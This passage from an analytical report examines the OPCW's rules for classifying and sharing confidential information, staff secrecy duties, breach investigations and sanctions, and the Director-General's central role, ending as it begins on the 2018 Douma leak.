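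The reports are also hard for outsiders to find. OPCW's *Notes by the Director-General*, a public list of papers for the 2014 Conference, has only five entries, none of them a confidentiality report. The list is evidently incomplete, because its reference numbers run up to 16. The OPCW's general annual reports are public, but those for 2020 and 2023 do not state how much confidential information it held. The 2020 report (OPCW, 2021) describes staff training, cybersecurity work and investigations of possible breaches, and the 2023 report has more detail about security.

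Other figures in the 2023 report give a rough idea of the flow. At the end of that year, member states had 5,401 declarable industrial facilities, and 85 states had submitted annual declarations about past activities. Inspectors visited 196 industrial sites in 2023. Each inspection produces a report, so the 1,723 industry inspections since 2015 must have produced about that many reports. Most were probably Protected if hosts followed the Policy's examples. Sample results, which the Policy classifies as Highly Protected, would be a small part of the total because inspectors took so few samples. This estimate is crude because it leaves out military inspections and correspondence, and because a single state that marked all its declarations Highly Protected could change the proportions.

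### Does the system classify too much?

The rules give states little reason to choose a low level or to lower one later. A state that marks a document Highly Protected faces no challenge and does almost none of the work of protecting it. The Secretariat must keep track of everyone who holds the document, and a second, senior official must normally approve any copying. Declassification requires the written consent of an official who gains nothing by giving it and could be blamed if the information turned out to matter. Levels are therefore likely to be set too high and to stay too high.

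The Annex suggests this would be a problem, since it requires criteria for the "justified durability" of confidentiality, and a level that lasts forever because somebody left out a date has no obvious justification. Overuse could also weaken the highest level, because staff who constantly see it on trivial papers may take it less seriously on important ones. If classification keeps too much from the public, outsiders also have less reason to trust the OPCW's conclusions, as Greco found with the IAEA's nuclear inspectors.

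The main argument for the existing rules is that states would otherwise withhold information. This argument is not very persuasive for declarations, because the Convention requires them whatever level the OPCW gives them, although a nervous government might fill them in less completely. It is much stronger for inspections, where the host can cover equipment, close rooms and insist that papers stay at the site. A host might show inspectors an unrelated workshop to prove it is harmless, but is less likely to do so if officials in The Hague can later decide that the details are not sensitive.

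High classification levels also do less damage at the OPCW than they might in a national government, because other member states can still receive the information they need to judge compliance and the OPCW can still publish its conclusions. In 2023, for example, the Director-General sent the Executive Council a note on Syria whose reference number includes "HP", for Highly Protected. The OPCW's public annual report still quoted the main finding, that Syria's declaration "still cannot be considered accurate and complete". After the 2018 nerve agent attack in Salisbury, England, the Secretariat released a public summary six days before it presented the classified full report to the Executive Council, according to Arms Control Law's *Novichok between opinion and fact* (2018). In both cases, the public could read the OPCW's conclusions but not all the evidence behind them.

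The OPCW (2025) changed the terms of its secure electronic exchange system so that member states can receive documents classified up to Highly Protected through it, which reduces one practical burden of handling them. However, the system had only 119 active users at the end of 2023, from 63 member states, or about a third of all members.

There is no good measure of how much over-classification occurs. The 25 low-impact breaches by member states in 2023 might mean that governments put high levels on harmless information and then failed to follow the rules, or equally that they mishandled sensitive documents and were lucky. The OPCW did not publish enough detail to tell which. Figures on how many documents it holds at each level, and how often states agree to lower a document's level, would be more useful.

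Even so, the argument about withholding supports state control over the level much better than it supports unlimited duration. A host deciding what to show inspectors mainly needs to know that nobody will lower the level against its wishes. It could keep that assurance if levels expired after, say, 20 years unless it renewed them. Some information, such as details that would help someone make a nerve agent, would need renewal indefinitely. The main danger is that a small National Authority might miss the deadline and lose protection for important information.

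A safer change would be to require the Director-General to ask each state about its old documents at fixed intervals, and to leave the classification in place if the state did not reply. The Policy already allows the Director-General to ask, so states would give up nothing. Many might ignore the requests, but at least some documents would lose their classification because a government had looked at them and decided they no longer mattered.

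## Who may see classified information

The need-to-know rule applies to everyone in the OPCW. Under the Policy, nobody is entitled to confidential information "by virtue of status or level alone", and each person must have a task that requires it. For example, neither a division head in the Secretariat nor an ambassador on the Executive Council has a right to read a sample result just because of their position.

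The number of readers depends little on the classification level. Even a Restricted paper about the Secretariat's internal affairs might go to only five people. The level affects how formal the decision to grant access must be and how closely the Secretariat tracks the document afterwards. The Director-General has the final say on who needs to know, except where the Convention gives member states a right to the information.

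The Policy also uses "dissemination" to mean passing information within the OPCW or to member governments, and "release" to mean passing it to anyone else, including newspapers, the United Nations and governments that have not joined the Convention.

### How a staff member gets access

Suppose the Secretariat hires an analyst to check declarations, including those from the imaginary country with the thiodiglycol plant. Under the Annex and the Policy, access works like this:

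1. The job has a formal description that specifies what confidential information, if any, the analyst needs.
2. The Secretariat notifies the country at least 30 days before the analyst gets clearance. If the analyst compares declarations from many countries, each of them must get a notice.
3. The Secretariat enters the analyst in a register of staff who regularly use confidential information about that country.
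4. A senior executive authorises access to material that is directly relevant to the analyst's duties. For Protected and Highly Protected information, the permission must refer explicitly to those duties. For Highly Protected information, it must also set out in writing, case by case, what the analyst may see.
5. The Secretariat records who has had access to each document, with the date and time. Staff log in to computer systems individually, so that nobody can use a colleague's name.
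6. If the analyst needs to copy a Highly Protected document, another senior staff member must normally consent. Each copy has a number. Spare copies go back to a filing clerk, who files or destroys them and records which.

The Secretariat must regularly audit its computer access records. The Office of Internal Oversight audits the whole confidentiality regime and must stay separate from the units that run it. The Director-General's annual report should give the number of clearances granted.

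These controls work better against casual curiosity than against someone with legitimate access. If 30 people opened a report before it appeared in a newspaper, investigators can identify all 30 from the log but can't tell from it who leaked the report. A vague job description also weakens the controls, because it could justify almost any request.

The need-to-know rule also applies within inspection teams. The host state, the plant and the team are supposed to agree on what each inspector may see. For example, a chemist who takes samples may not need to read the sales ledger.

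### When a state objects to a clearance

A government may dislike the choice of analyst, perhaps because the person once worked for a rival chemical company. The Annex doesn't let the government veto the clearance, but it does require 30 days' notice, which is enough time to complain. The OPCW calls the clearance "proposed" at this stage, so the Director-General can still change the decision. However, neither the Annex nor the Policy requires the Director-General to wait for the government's agreement, give reasons or reply.

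A sensible Director-General would probably listen to a government, because the OPCW depends on governments to cooperate during inspections. The notice helps a government whose diplomats in The Hague read it. It helps a company less, because it goes only to the company's government, which may not pass it on.

For inspectors, the Secretariat's notice that it proposes to designate them counts as the 30 days' notice. The Verification Annex lets a state reject a proposed inspector in writing within 30 days of acknowledging the list of names, and that person then cannot take part in inspections there. A state can therefore stop someone from inspecting its plants more easily than it can stop them from seeing its classified information.

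### What every government receives

Paragraph 2(b) of the Annex makes a large exception to case-by-case access. Member states judge each other's compliance, so the Secretariat must routinely give all of them the data they need to do this. The Annex lists three kinds:

- initial and annual declarations;
- general reports on the results and effectiveness of verification;
- anything else that the Convention requires the OPCW to supply to all member states.

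Under the Policy, each state has an "unquestionable need to know" this data. Secretariat staff must send it without seeking further approval, whatever its classification level.

Reports on routine inspections of individual plants are not on the list. If a state wants one for a narrower purpose, such as clearing up a doubt about a neighbour's compliance, the Director-General or a senior delegate must confirm that the state needs it, and any state that supplied the information or is its subject must normally agree. So a government can usually stop a rival from reading the inspection report on one of its plants, but not the plant's declaration. Reports on challenge inspections, however, go to all member states under Article IX of the Convention.

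Under paragraph 2(b), up to 192 foreign governments may learn that the thiodiglycol company made 400 tonnes last year. Some of those governments may own competing companies. Many others have no declarable industry of their own, so they have less to fear from a retaliatory leak. The OPCW (2026) lists 90 states with declarable activities that submitted declarations for 2024, fewer than half of its members.

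In practice, fewer governments may receive the data than are entitled to it. The Secretariat provides copies at states' request, so a government that never asks may never get them. According to the OPCW's *Update on the Secure Information Exchange System* (2026), the Secretariat used the system (SIX) in 2025 to send declarations to 35 states, notices about mismatched trade figures to 44, and the annual Verification Implementation Report to only two. Other governments may have collected paper copies, so the total number of recipients could be much higher.

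The Secretariat redacted the declarations before sending them, and the update does not describe the redactions. Redaction protects companies, but it is hard to reconcile with paragraph 2(b), which lists the declarations themselves, not excerpts. The best defence of redaction is probably that states need only the parts relevant to compliance.

### From paper to encrypted files

As late as July 2014, physical exchange was the only authorised way to transmit classified information, according to the OPCW's *Secure Information Exchange (SIX)* (2014). Under guidance from the OPCW (2008), the Secretariat faxed a state's mission to say that "a document" was ready, omitting the title if it was also confidential. An authorised representative then went by appointment to a particular room, where two staff members checked the visitor's OPCW identity card and handed over the document. When the Conference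 or the Executive Council was due to discuss a confidential paper, each state got one copy, and Secretariat staff could not make extra copies of papers that states had collected.

SIX has grown steadily but is still far from universal. The OPCW (2017) counted 44 registered states and 73 users in July 2017. By April 2026 there were 69 states and 137 users. States use the system mainly for classified material, which made up about 86 percent of the 2,588 documents they had sent through it by then.

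Each state can name up to four SIX users, who have their own encryption keys. The system logs everything they do on it and notifies the sender when a recipient downloads a file, but the OPCW has no record of what happens to the file after that. If an official prints it and gives it to colleagues, only that official's government could know.

Using SIX is optional, but under the terms in the OPCW's *Update on the Secure Information Exchange System* (2025), users can receive classified information about states that have not registered. Even if a government insists on delivering its own declaration by hand, the Secretariat can then send it to other states electronically.

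### How governments must protect the information

Each government must protect the information it receives according to that information's classification level. This generally means protecting it at least as well as comparable information of its own. The Policy allows for differences in practice between countries.

This standard is weak where a government protects its own secrets badly, because it can protect the OPCW's secrets equally badly and still meet the standard. The Policy also requires national procedures to be consistent with its handling principles, including need to know. That should rule out the worst practices, such as leaving declarations in an open office, but each government still decides most of the details.

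*Collecting Information at the National Level for Declaration Under the Chemical Weapons* (Tanzman and Kellman, 2000), a review of options for national legislation, reported that most countries protected confidential business information by law. Some treated the information as property, while others relied on contract law or rules against unfair competition. Foreign companies typically got the same protection as local ones, which in some countries was almost none. Some countries also required the government to publish information it held, which could expose business secrets unless the law contained a suitable exception.

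Penalties for officials who leaked information also varied, with maximum prison terms of ten years in South Africa and two in Britain. These examples are old, and the paper was mainly about data that companies give to their own governments. But a National Authority may also handle declarations from abroad, and weak security would put both kinds of data at risk.

The OPCW has few ways to find out which governments have weak security. If asked, a state must explain how it handles OPCW information, which under the Policy includes naming the individuals who have received it. The Director-General could request regular reports from every member state. But the Policy requires the answer only to confirm that the state's standards meet its obligations. Tanzman and Kellman suggested that each National Authority record everyone to whom it discloses business information. Without such a record, a government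 could not reliably name the recipients.

Melono reminded states in 2024 that each must handle information according to its classification. However, the annual report to the Conference that Melono described covers the Secretariat's handling. The OPCW sends inspectors to check what governments declare about their chemicals, but it relies on what governments tell it about how they store other countries' confidential information.

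Governments would probably refuse to let OPCW staff inspect their ministries, and such visits could expose secrets. Regularly asking them for the names of recipients would be less intrusive, and the Director-General already has the power to do so. This would force careless governments to find out who had the documents, though it would not catch a government that lied.

### Outside experts and observers

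Some people outside the Secretariat need confidential information to do work for the OPCW. They include experts who help investigate alleged chemical attacks and staff at the designated laboratories that analyse samples. The Director-General or one senior delegate must authorise their access after establishing that they need it. The Secretariat must also notify the state concerned, but the Policy sets no 30-day period for these notices.

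Each recipient must be bound by a secrecy agreement and receives only the minimum information needed for the task. Before sharing it with anyone else outside the Secretariat, a recipient must make sure that person also has a need to know and written authorisation from the Director-General or the delegate.

The OPCW may assess how well an outside person or organisation would protect the information before approving them, but the Policy provides for no similar assessment of member governments. A laboratory that receives one sample can therefore face a stricter check than a ministry that receives declarations from dozens of countries.

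Observers at challenge inspections are a more awkward case because they represent the government making the accusation. The state that requests the inspection can send an observer, who may see confidential information if the inspected state grants access. The requesting state is fully responsible for the observer and must ensure that the Policy binds the observer individually. It must also have penalties available for leaks by the observer, comparable to those for its own officials.

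The inspected state may not find this very reassuring. If the observer passes military secrets to the requesting government, the government that should punish the leak also gains from it. The inspected state can protect itself better by limiting what the observer sees. The arrangement is also untested, as are challenge inspections themselves.

### Release to the public and the United Nations

The Director-General can publish only some unclassified information without asking member states. This includes general information about how the Convention is working, if the Conference has approved that type for release and it does not relate to a specific state. It also includes factual information about the OPCW itself, apart from security and personnel matters. The Director-General can also publish unclassified information about a state if that state requests or agrees to its release. Any other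 request to publish goes to the Executive Council or the Conference.

The OPCW can release confidential information about a particular state outside the organization if that state requests or agrees to it. Otherwise, the Director-General drafts a proposal, consults those concerned and puts the information into a less sensitive form where possible. The Executive Council or the Conference then decides whether to release it. The proposal can include conditions, such as a date by which the recipient must destroy the document, or a rule that the recipient may see it only on a screen during a meeting.

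It is unclear whether the state concerned can veto the release. The Policy says the Director-General is "required to obtain" the state's written consent, which sounds like a veto, but it also forbids a state to withhold consent to avoid its obligations under the Convention. It does not specify who decides when a state is doing so. The Executive Council or the Conference would probably have to, since one of them already decides on the release.

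The Policy gives three examples of limited release, all involving the United Nations:

- The Executive Council brings a matter to the General Assembly and the Security Council.
- The Conference does the same.
- Either body asks the International Court of Justice for an opinion, with the General Assembly's authorisation.

Before any classified information goes to an outside organisation, the Director-General must confirm that the organisation can protect it and agree on how it will do so. This is another check that member governments do not face.

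The United Nations also receives regular reports that are suitable for publication. The United Nations' *Implementation of the Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling* passed the OPCW's annual report for 2017 to the General Assembly under an agreement between the two organisations. The OPCW also sends monthly reports on Syria to the Security Council through the Secretary-General. In 2015, the Director-General planned to include reports by the Fact-Finding Mission, which investigates alleged chemical attacks there (OPCW, 2024). Because these reports can be published, they are poor evidence of how well the United Nations would protect a classified file.

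Published reports can still be quite specific. For example, the OPCW reported that 19 issues with Syria's declaration were still open in November 2020. One concerned a plant that Syria said had never made chemical weapons, although the evidence, including samples, indicated otherwise.

### Coded plant names

The Secretariat must also store information in a form that does not directly identify the plant it came from, as far as effective verification allows. It uses codes so that someone who finds a stray page about a plant's production does not immediately know whose plant it is.

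Replacing a plant's name with a code hides its identity only if other plants also fit the rest of the description. Member states have more than 5,000 declarable plants, so a code alone reveals very little. But suppose a file also includes the plant's product, thiodiglycol, which leaves 20 candidates, and its country, which leaves three. If the file also gives the plant's output as about 400 tonnes a year, and only one of the three makes that much, anyone who knows the industry can identify it.

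Codes are least effective at hiding the identity of the most sensitive plants, because there are so few of them. For Schedule 1 chemicals, which include warfare agents, the Verification Annex generally allows each state only one main production facility, with some smaller exceptions. If a file mentions that kind of facility and the country, the code does almost nothing to hide which plant it is.

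Declarations make it even easier to match a coded file to a plant. They include plants' names and locations, so a government that has the declarations can compare their details with the file, unless the Secretariat has redacted the parts that identify the plant.

The Secretariat could hide more by also removing the country, the chemical and the quantities, but then the file would be useless for checking compliance, which the Annex puts first. A company whose plant has no close equivalent should therefore not count on a code to protect it, and has more reason to press its government to keep sensitive papers locked up at the site.

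## Staff duties and the Director-General's investigation of a breach

Codes, locked cabinets and access logs cannot protect what inspectors and analysts remember, so the OPCW also relies on its staff's personal duties, and on investigating and punishing people who ignore them. Part B of the Annex contains the duties. Part D and the Policy's breach procedures cover breaches and put the Director-General in charge at almost every stage.

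### What staff owe

Under the OPCW Annex, inspectors and other staff, including the Director-General, may not disclose confidential information from their work to anyone unauthorised. The same paragraph also bars them from giving any state, organisation or person outside the Secretariat any information, confidential or not, that they have through their work on a member state. Taken literally, this broader rule would stop inspectors from giving the host their preliminary findings, so it only makes sense alongside the rules on authorised disclosure. In practice, an inspector can't decide alone that an unclassified fact about a plant is harmless enough to mention at a conference.

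Staff need permission to speak to the media, give talks or write about their work, according to *Deniers of chemical attacks in Syria claim employment tribunal’s ruling proves them* (2026), an al-bab blog post about a former inspector's appeal.

Part B also bans unnecessary requests and records during inspections. These bans are harder to enforce than the ban on disclosure, because an unnecessary question to a plant manager goes unrecorded unless the host complains, and the inspector can usually link the question to the mandate.

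The Annex also requires performance reviewers to pay specific attention to each employee's record of protecting confidential information. This can catch carelessness that never causes a leak, such as leaving papers on a desk every evening. It is much less useful against deliberate leakers, who may have perfect records until they leak.

The OPCW Policy requires continuing training, including reminders of the penalties. When a reorganisation affects people who handle confidential material, extra training should follow, preferably within three months. Since 2017, the Policy has counted consultants and other contracted personnel as staff members, so an outside technician who maintains the document system has the same duties.

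### Lifelong duty, five-year agreement

Paragraph 7 of the Annex forbids staff to disclose confidential information "even after termination of their functions", and sets no end date. Paragraph 9 requires each staff member to sign an individual secrecy agreement with the Secretariat, which covers their employment and the following five years. The Annex does not explain why the two periods differ.

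Suppose an inspector leaves the OPCW in 2026 and tells a chemical company in 2033 about a catalyst at a plant the inspector once visited. The secrecy agreement expired in 2031, so the OPCW no longer has a signed promise in force. The disclosure still violates paragraph 7, and it is still a breach under the Policy, which sets no time limit.

This could matter in court because the Annex is part of a treaty between governments. Many national courts would hesitate to enforce a treaty directly against an individual, but a signed agreement at least resembles an ordinary contract. Under the Policy, when the Director-General considers waiving a staff member's immunity, somebody should also review the person's secrecy agreement "for its possible use in legal action". In the 2033 case, the reviewer would find that the agreement had expired.

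The most sensible reading is that paragraph 7 creates the duty and the agreement gives the OPCW an extra way to enforce it for a limited time. The time limit is reasonable because many process secrets lose their value as competitors catch up, and because chemical engineers who plan to return to industry might refuse a job that exposed them to lawsuits for life. These reasons are much weaker for the layout of a military site or details that would help someone make a nerve agent.

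The five-year limit on secrecy agreements is also too short for open-ended classifications, because a report can remain Highly Protected decades after the agreements of everyone who wrote it have expired. Member states might lengthen the period through the shorter amendment procedure, although a government could object that extending legal liability is not an administrative or technical change.

### Breaches and violations

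The OPCW Policy defines a breach as any unauthorised disclosure of OPCW information to a person, government or private body, "regardless of the intention or the consequences". A violation occurs when someone creates a clear risk of unauthorised disclosure by failing to follow the rules for handling, protecting or sharing confidential information, even if no disclosure follows.

For example, suppose the analyst who checks the thiodiglycol plant's declarations tells a friend at a rival company that the plant sold 380 tonnes last year. The friend isn't interested and soon forgets the number. This is a breach because the friend had no authority to receive the information, though it is less serious because it caused no harm.

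Now suppose the analyst takes the plant's sample results home without permission and leaves them on a train. The railway returns the envelope an hour later, still sealed. This is a violation, because nobody read the results but anyone on the train could have.

If a passenger had opened the envelope, the analyst would have committed both. The Policy acknowledges that the two overlap considerably. A mistake that creates no clear risk is neither, so an archivist who forgets to number a copy that never leaves the safe has broken a rule but has not committed a violation in this sense.

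The definition of a breach does not require the information to be confidential. It also covers honest mistakes, which helps explain why nearly all the breaches in 2023 were handling errors by member states.

### How an investigation starts

The Director-General must promptly investigate after seeing "sufficient indication" that someone has violated a duty to protect confidential information, or after any member state alleges a breach.

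The Policy has included a definition of "sufficient indication" since 2017. It requires specific facts that support a reasonable belief that a violation has occurred. A document missing from a safe would probably meet this standard, but a general suspicion of a colleague would not.

Elsewhere, the Policy sets a lower threshold. The Director-General must also investigate after learning of a "reasonable possibility, or clear risk" of an unauthorised disclosure that breaks the rules or could harm a state, a company or the Convention. If an employee suddenly downloads hundreds of files at night, a leak is a reasonable possibility, although the downloads may not justify a belief that the employee broke any rule. The 2017 amendments left both standards in place, and a cautious Director-General would investigate when either is met.

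The Director-General must investigate when a member state alleges a breach, even if the leaked information was not that state's own. The allegation does not have to meet any standard of evidence. It should be in writing and, if possible, specify the information, the time and place of the breach, and the damage, but a state that cannot supply these details is still entitled to an investigation. This protects governments against a Director-General who would rather ignore an embarrassing leak. It also lets a government demand an investigation for political reasons, although the Director-General can close a baseless one after a preliminary review.

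A company has no such right, so it must go through its government or give the Director-General enough facts to amount to a sufficient indication of a breach.

Once the Director-General decides to proceed, the Secretariat should immediately notify any states, staff members and contractors involved. This seems risky because the special measures against a suspect become available only after the preliminary review, and a guilty employee could delete messages or copy more files before then. The Director-General can probably reduce the risk by immediately cutting off the employee's access under the ordinary need-to-know rule.

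### The preliminary review and interim measures

The Director-General directs the investigation personally but may assign the fact-finding to a senior staff member. It begins with a preliminary review of whether there is a prima facie case, meaning enough evidence that, if true, could lead a reasonable decision-maker to find a violation. Nobody has to decide at this stage whether the evidence is true, so a colleague's claim to have seen the analyst hand over the sales figure may be enough even if the analyst denies it.

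If there is no prima facie case, the Director-General can close the investigation and report that finding, or discuss it with the state that complained. If there is a prima facie case and the breach affects a member state's interests, the Director-General must tell the Executive Council that an investigation is under way. The Council gets specific information only on request and with the affected state's consent, so it may know that something leaked without knowing what it was or whose. The Policy does not require the Director-General to notify the Council if the breach affects only the Secretariat's interests.

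The Director-General can also take interim measures from this point until the investigation ends. A suspect who still works at the Secretariat can lose particular duties, access to certain information, or pay and benefits. In a serious case, the Director-General can suspend the person temporarily. The Secretariat should send the suspect a registered letter that gives the reasons and explains any way to challenge the decision.

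The Director-General has much less power over anyone else. If the evidence points to a member state, the Director-General can ask how it handled the information and propose immediate action, but the Executive Council decides. If it points to a private person or company, the Director-General can ask the government with jurisdiction over them for help, but sometimes needs the Council's approval first.

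### Evidence and reports

Investigators can search the OPCW's records, interview staff in confidence and examine material from governments. They may also consult people from the companies concerned if a government nominates them. Staff must supply facts that relate to the investigation and their professional responsibilities. Member states must cooperate "to the extent possible", which can include sharing the results of their own investigations. The Policy requires due process and forbids investigators from coercing anyone into giving information.

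These powers work well for tracing a document inside the Secretariat but are weak once the document leaves it, because the OPCW has no police force to seize a former employee's laptop or a competitor's files.

The Policy sets no deadline for completing an investigation, but if one takes more than three months from the decision to proceed, the Director-General should issue a progress report explaining what investigators have done and what is delaying them. If the delays cannot be overcome, the Director-General can end the investigation and request that the Confidentiality Commission consider the case.

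The people under investigation do not receive the progress report, in which the Director-General explains the delay to the others involved. An employee could therefore go without pay for many months without receiving that explanation. The breach procedures set no maximum period for suspending pay, though the staff rules may offer some protection.

The final report has two versions. The full version contains the detailed facts and goes only to those directly involved, including any staff member it implicates and the state that made the allegation. The modified version leaves out specific confidential material and irrelevant private details. Any member state can ask for it, and the Director-General summarises it in the annual confidentiality report to the Conference. A company whose secret leaked does not automatically get either version unless it was directly involved in the investigation,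 so it may depend on its government to find out what happened. If there was no breach or violation, the report should include a statement exonerating the accused.

When the report finds a breach, it should assess how serious it was by considering:

- whether the person acted deliberately, accidentally or through negligence;
- whether the breach violated the Policy, the Director-General's directives or a specific agreement, such as a secrecy agreement;
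- how much actual or potential damage it did;
- how much private advantage anyone gained from it, including any intention to benefit or harm someone else.

The case of the analyst whose friend forgot the sales figure is easy to judge. The analyst spoke deliberately, but nobody gained and the company probably lost nothing. It would be harder to compare an employee who carelessly loses a file and ruins a company with one who sells a file to a buyer who never uses it. The Policy does not weight or rank the factors, so the Director-General has to decide whether intent or damage matters more.

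None of these factors covers someone who leaks information to expose misconduct. The Director-General could count the absence of private gain in that person's favour, but the list does not require leniency for disclosures in the public interest. Someone who leaks because they wrongly believe the OPCW is hiding something may also do more damage than someone who leaks for money.

### Who faces which sanction

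| Responsible for the breach | What the Director-General can do | What depends on a government or another OPCW body |
|---|---|---|
| Serving staff member | Discipline the person under the staff rules; waive immunity in a serious case | Prosecution |
| Former staff member | Censure the person in writing, bar re-employment, withdraw financial or other entitlements; waive any remaining immunity in a serious case | Prosecution |
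| Private person or company | Report the finding and seek legal action | Legal action by the government with jurisdiction |
| Member state | Demand details of how it handled the information; take the matter to the Executive Council | Legal action by that state; further action by the Council; the Commission if there is a dispute |

For serving staff, the Policy requires the Director-General to weigh the severity of the breach and the person's degree of responsibility. It leaves the available punishments to the OPCW's *Staff Regulations and Interim Staff Rules*.

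Former staff face weaker penalties. The most tangible is losing money that the OPCW still owes them, such as entitlements connected with its Provident Fund, a staff savings scheme. If someone left ten years ago and has already withdrawn the money, the Director-General can do little more than write a critical letter and refuse to rehire them. That may still hurt someone who works in disarmament, where the OPCW's opinion matters to employers, but it would have little effect on an engineer whose new company was happy to receive the information.

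When a private person or company is responsible for a breach, the OPCW depends on the government with jurisdiction over them to act. If that government has not joined the Convention, the Director-General may seek authority from the Executive Council or the Conference to approach it and encourage it to act.

If the investigation finds a member state responsible, that state must help resolve the matter and "take appropriate legal action". This could work if an official sold information for personal profit, since the government would have its own reasons to punish the official. It is less likely to work if the official was following orders, because the government would have to punish someone for obeying it.

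The report should also contain concrete proposals to prevent another breach. The Director-General can change the Secretariat's working procedures immediately and recommend changes to the Policy at the next meeting of the Conference. For the common handling errors, better procedures are probably more useful than punishment.

### What the 2017 amendments added

The 2017 revision is the latest version of the Policy listed on the OPCW's *Confidentiality Commission* documents page. It made several changes to the breach procedures.

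| Subject | Before 2017 | Since 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Interim measures against serving staff | Loss of duties or access, or temporary suspension | The same, and also suspension of pay and benefits |
| Sanctions on former staff | Any measure that the staff rules still allowed, including loss of financial entitlements | Written censure, a ban on re-employment, or loss of entitlements |
| Joint Disciplinary Committee, an internal body that gives recommendations on discipline | No exemption for cases against former staff | The Director-General can punish former staff without its recommendation |
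| Progress report after three months | Sent to everyone who would receive the final report | Sent to those due the full report, except the people under investigation |

The OPCW could therefore already take away Provident Fund entitlements. Written censure and the ban on re-employment were new to the Policy but may not have been entirely new powers, because the old text allowed whatever the staff rules still permitted. The OPCW said the change provided "clarity" about how it could act against former staff. It also called the power to stop pay a clarification, intended to let the Director-General freeze funds under the OPCW's control.

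All four changes in the table favour the investigator. The amendments also gave accused staff some protections, including written notice of an investigation and clearer standards for opening and continuing one. But the exemption from the Joint Disciplinary Committee removed a second opinion just as the Policy first explicitly listed the penalties for former staff. The Committee might have slowed cases down, but that seems a weak objection when the accused has left the OPCW and can no longer open its files.

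### When staff can face a national court

OPCW staff have immunity from national courts for their official acts. Without it, a government could prosecute an inspector for reporting something it wanted to hide. The immunity can also shield a leaker, so the Annex lets the Director-General waive it after a serious breach.

Under the Policy, immunity can be waived only if the investigation has also established that the individual was responsible and the breach caused damage. At the same time, the Director-General should hold confidential consultations about which country's courts could hear the case. The staff member can appeal against a waiver under the staff rules.

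The damage condition is stricter than the test for how serious a breach is, which also counts potential damage. If a staff member sold a Highly Protected file but the police arrested the buyer before anyone read it, the Director-General could treat the breach as very serious and dismiss the seller where the staff rules allow it. However, it would be hard to argue that the breach had caused damage, so the seller might keep immunity. The OPCW could answer that any deliberate sale damages confidence in the Convention, and probably would if it strongly wanted a prosecution.

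A waiver of immunity removes only one obstacle to prosecution. The OPCW has no criminal court, so some country must have jurisdiction over the person or the act, a law that makes the act a crime, and a prosecutor willing to bring the case.

An inspector from country A might copy a file about a plant in country B while working in the Netherlands, then sell it to a company in country C. Country A may have laws against leaks by its own officials but none covering citizens who work for international organisations. Country B suffered the loss, but its trade secrets law may not cover copying done abroad. The Netherlands might decline to prosecute because no Dutch company lost anything. Country C's government may be reluctant to act because its company benefited from the information.

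The Policy is meant to prevent this outcome but leaves the decisions to governments. Member states should make sure that a waiver can lead to proceedings if the Director-General or a state affected by the breach requests them. They keep the "primary responsibility" for deciding case by case whether their law applies, and the Policy explicitly does not prescribe what national laws must contain. The expert group that drafted the Policy left the role of national courts unsettled. More than 20 years later, the current Policy still allows but does not require the Conference to consider an arrangement to ensure a consistent response.

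Immunity is a smaller obstacle when someone leaks after leaving the OPCW. Former staff may keep immunity for what they did during their service, but a later disclosure is not part of that service. A prosecutor may therefore not need a waiver, though a law must still make the disclosure a crime.

### One person in charge

The Director-General runs the confidentiality system and also decides whether the evidence justifies an investigation, directs it, writes the report, chooses the punishment and decides on immunity. Under the OPCW Staff Regulations, the Director-General issues and enforces the staff rules. Companies routinely investigate and discipline their own employees too, but unlike the OPCW, they don't normally hold secrets on behalf of 193 governments.

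There are good reasons to give the Director-General this role. An outside investigator would need to see the leaked information, and probably related documents, so more people would learn the secret. The Director-General can also act quickly, because the records, the computer logs and most of the witnesses are in the same building. Member states might not agree on an outsider, especially if the leak involved two hostile governments. And if the Policy divided the responsibility among several bodies, each could blame the others for a failure.

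The Director-General may be at fault for the leak under investigation. If 200 people had access to a file that only ten needed, the right conclusion might be that the Secretariat's access rules were poor, but blaming the leaker would be more comfortable. The Director-General must recommend improvements, but nobody outside the Secretariat checks whether the report has missed the most important one. A Director-General could also find no prima facie case in order to avoid a scandal, or be too harsh with a leaker who had criticised the management.

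The Confidentiality Commission saw a similar problem in its own arrangements. In an early report, published by the OPCW, it opposed letting a branch of the Secretariat act as its registry, the office that handles case documents, because this could create "an appearance of conflict of interest" in disputes involving the OPCW. It recommended the Permanent Court of Arbitration instead. If this mostly clerical work is too sensitive to leave with the Secretariat, the case for independence is considerably stronger for deciding who is to blame.

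Several safeguards limit the Director-General's discretion. A member state can force an investigation and, if dissatisfied with the result, ask for the Commission to consider the case. The Executive Council learns of any prima facie case that affects a state. The Office of Internal Oversight, which audits the system, is independent of the people it audits but not of the Director-General, who supervises the auditing.

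These checks mostly protect governments, and the main protection for staff is the right to appeal. In 2020 the OPCW censured a former inspector over disclosures about its Douma investigation. The inspector took the case to the International Labour Organization's tribunal, which hears employment disputes for international bodies. According to al-bab, the tribunal found that the OPCW had not followed due process and awarded the inspector 20,000 euros, less than the 350,000 initially sought. It ruled on the procedure and did not endorse the inspector's claims about the attack.

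The ruling shows that an outside body can hold the OPCW to its promise of due process. But it came about five years after the censure, and the sum is small for an organisation that wants to discourage leaks. An appeal also helps only people whom the Director-General punishes. If the Director-General wrongly closes a case, a company whose secret was stolen cannot appeal.

The same tribunal set aside the dismissal of a Director-General, José Bustani, as the legal commentary *Casenote* describes. The Conference had dismissed him in 2002, under heavy pressure from the United States, before his term had ended. An investigation of a breach may have to conclude that a powerful government leaked information, and a Director-General who can lose the job for displeasing that government has a reason to be careful about saying so. Bustani's later success at the tribunal is some reassurance, but most officials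 would still want to avoid being dismissed.

The breach procedures also do not name anyone else to investigate if the Director-General is the suspect, even though the Annex explicitly applies the duty of silence to the Director-General. The Executive Council or the Conference would presumably have to improvise. Member states could fix this by agreeing in advance on a short list of outside investigators, who would sign secrecy agreements and take over only when the evidence implicated the Director-General or a close deputy. Ordinary cases would keep the advantages of an internal investigation. A few more people might see the leaked information when outsiders took over, but no one would have to investigate themselves or their boss.

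## The leak of the Douma engineering assessment

The best-documented use of the breach procedure followed a disagreement among OPCW inspectors. On 7 April 2018, dozens of people died in Douma, a Syrian town near Damascus. The United States, Britain and France blamed the deaths on a chemical attack by the Syrian government and fired missiles at Syria a week later. Syria and its ally Russia said rebels had staged the scene.

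The OPCW's Fact-Finding Mission had to establish whether a chemical weapon had been used, but not who had used it. In its final report of 1 March 2019, it found reasonable grounds to believe that one had been used and that the chemical was probably chlorine. It thought the gas could have come from two yellow cylinders at the scene, according to al-bab's *Leaked OPCW documents* (2019). In a report that member states received in January 2023, another OPCW team attributed the attack to a Syrian air force helicopter, according to the OPCW's *Director-General's Statement* (2023).

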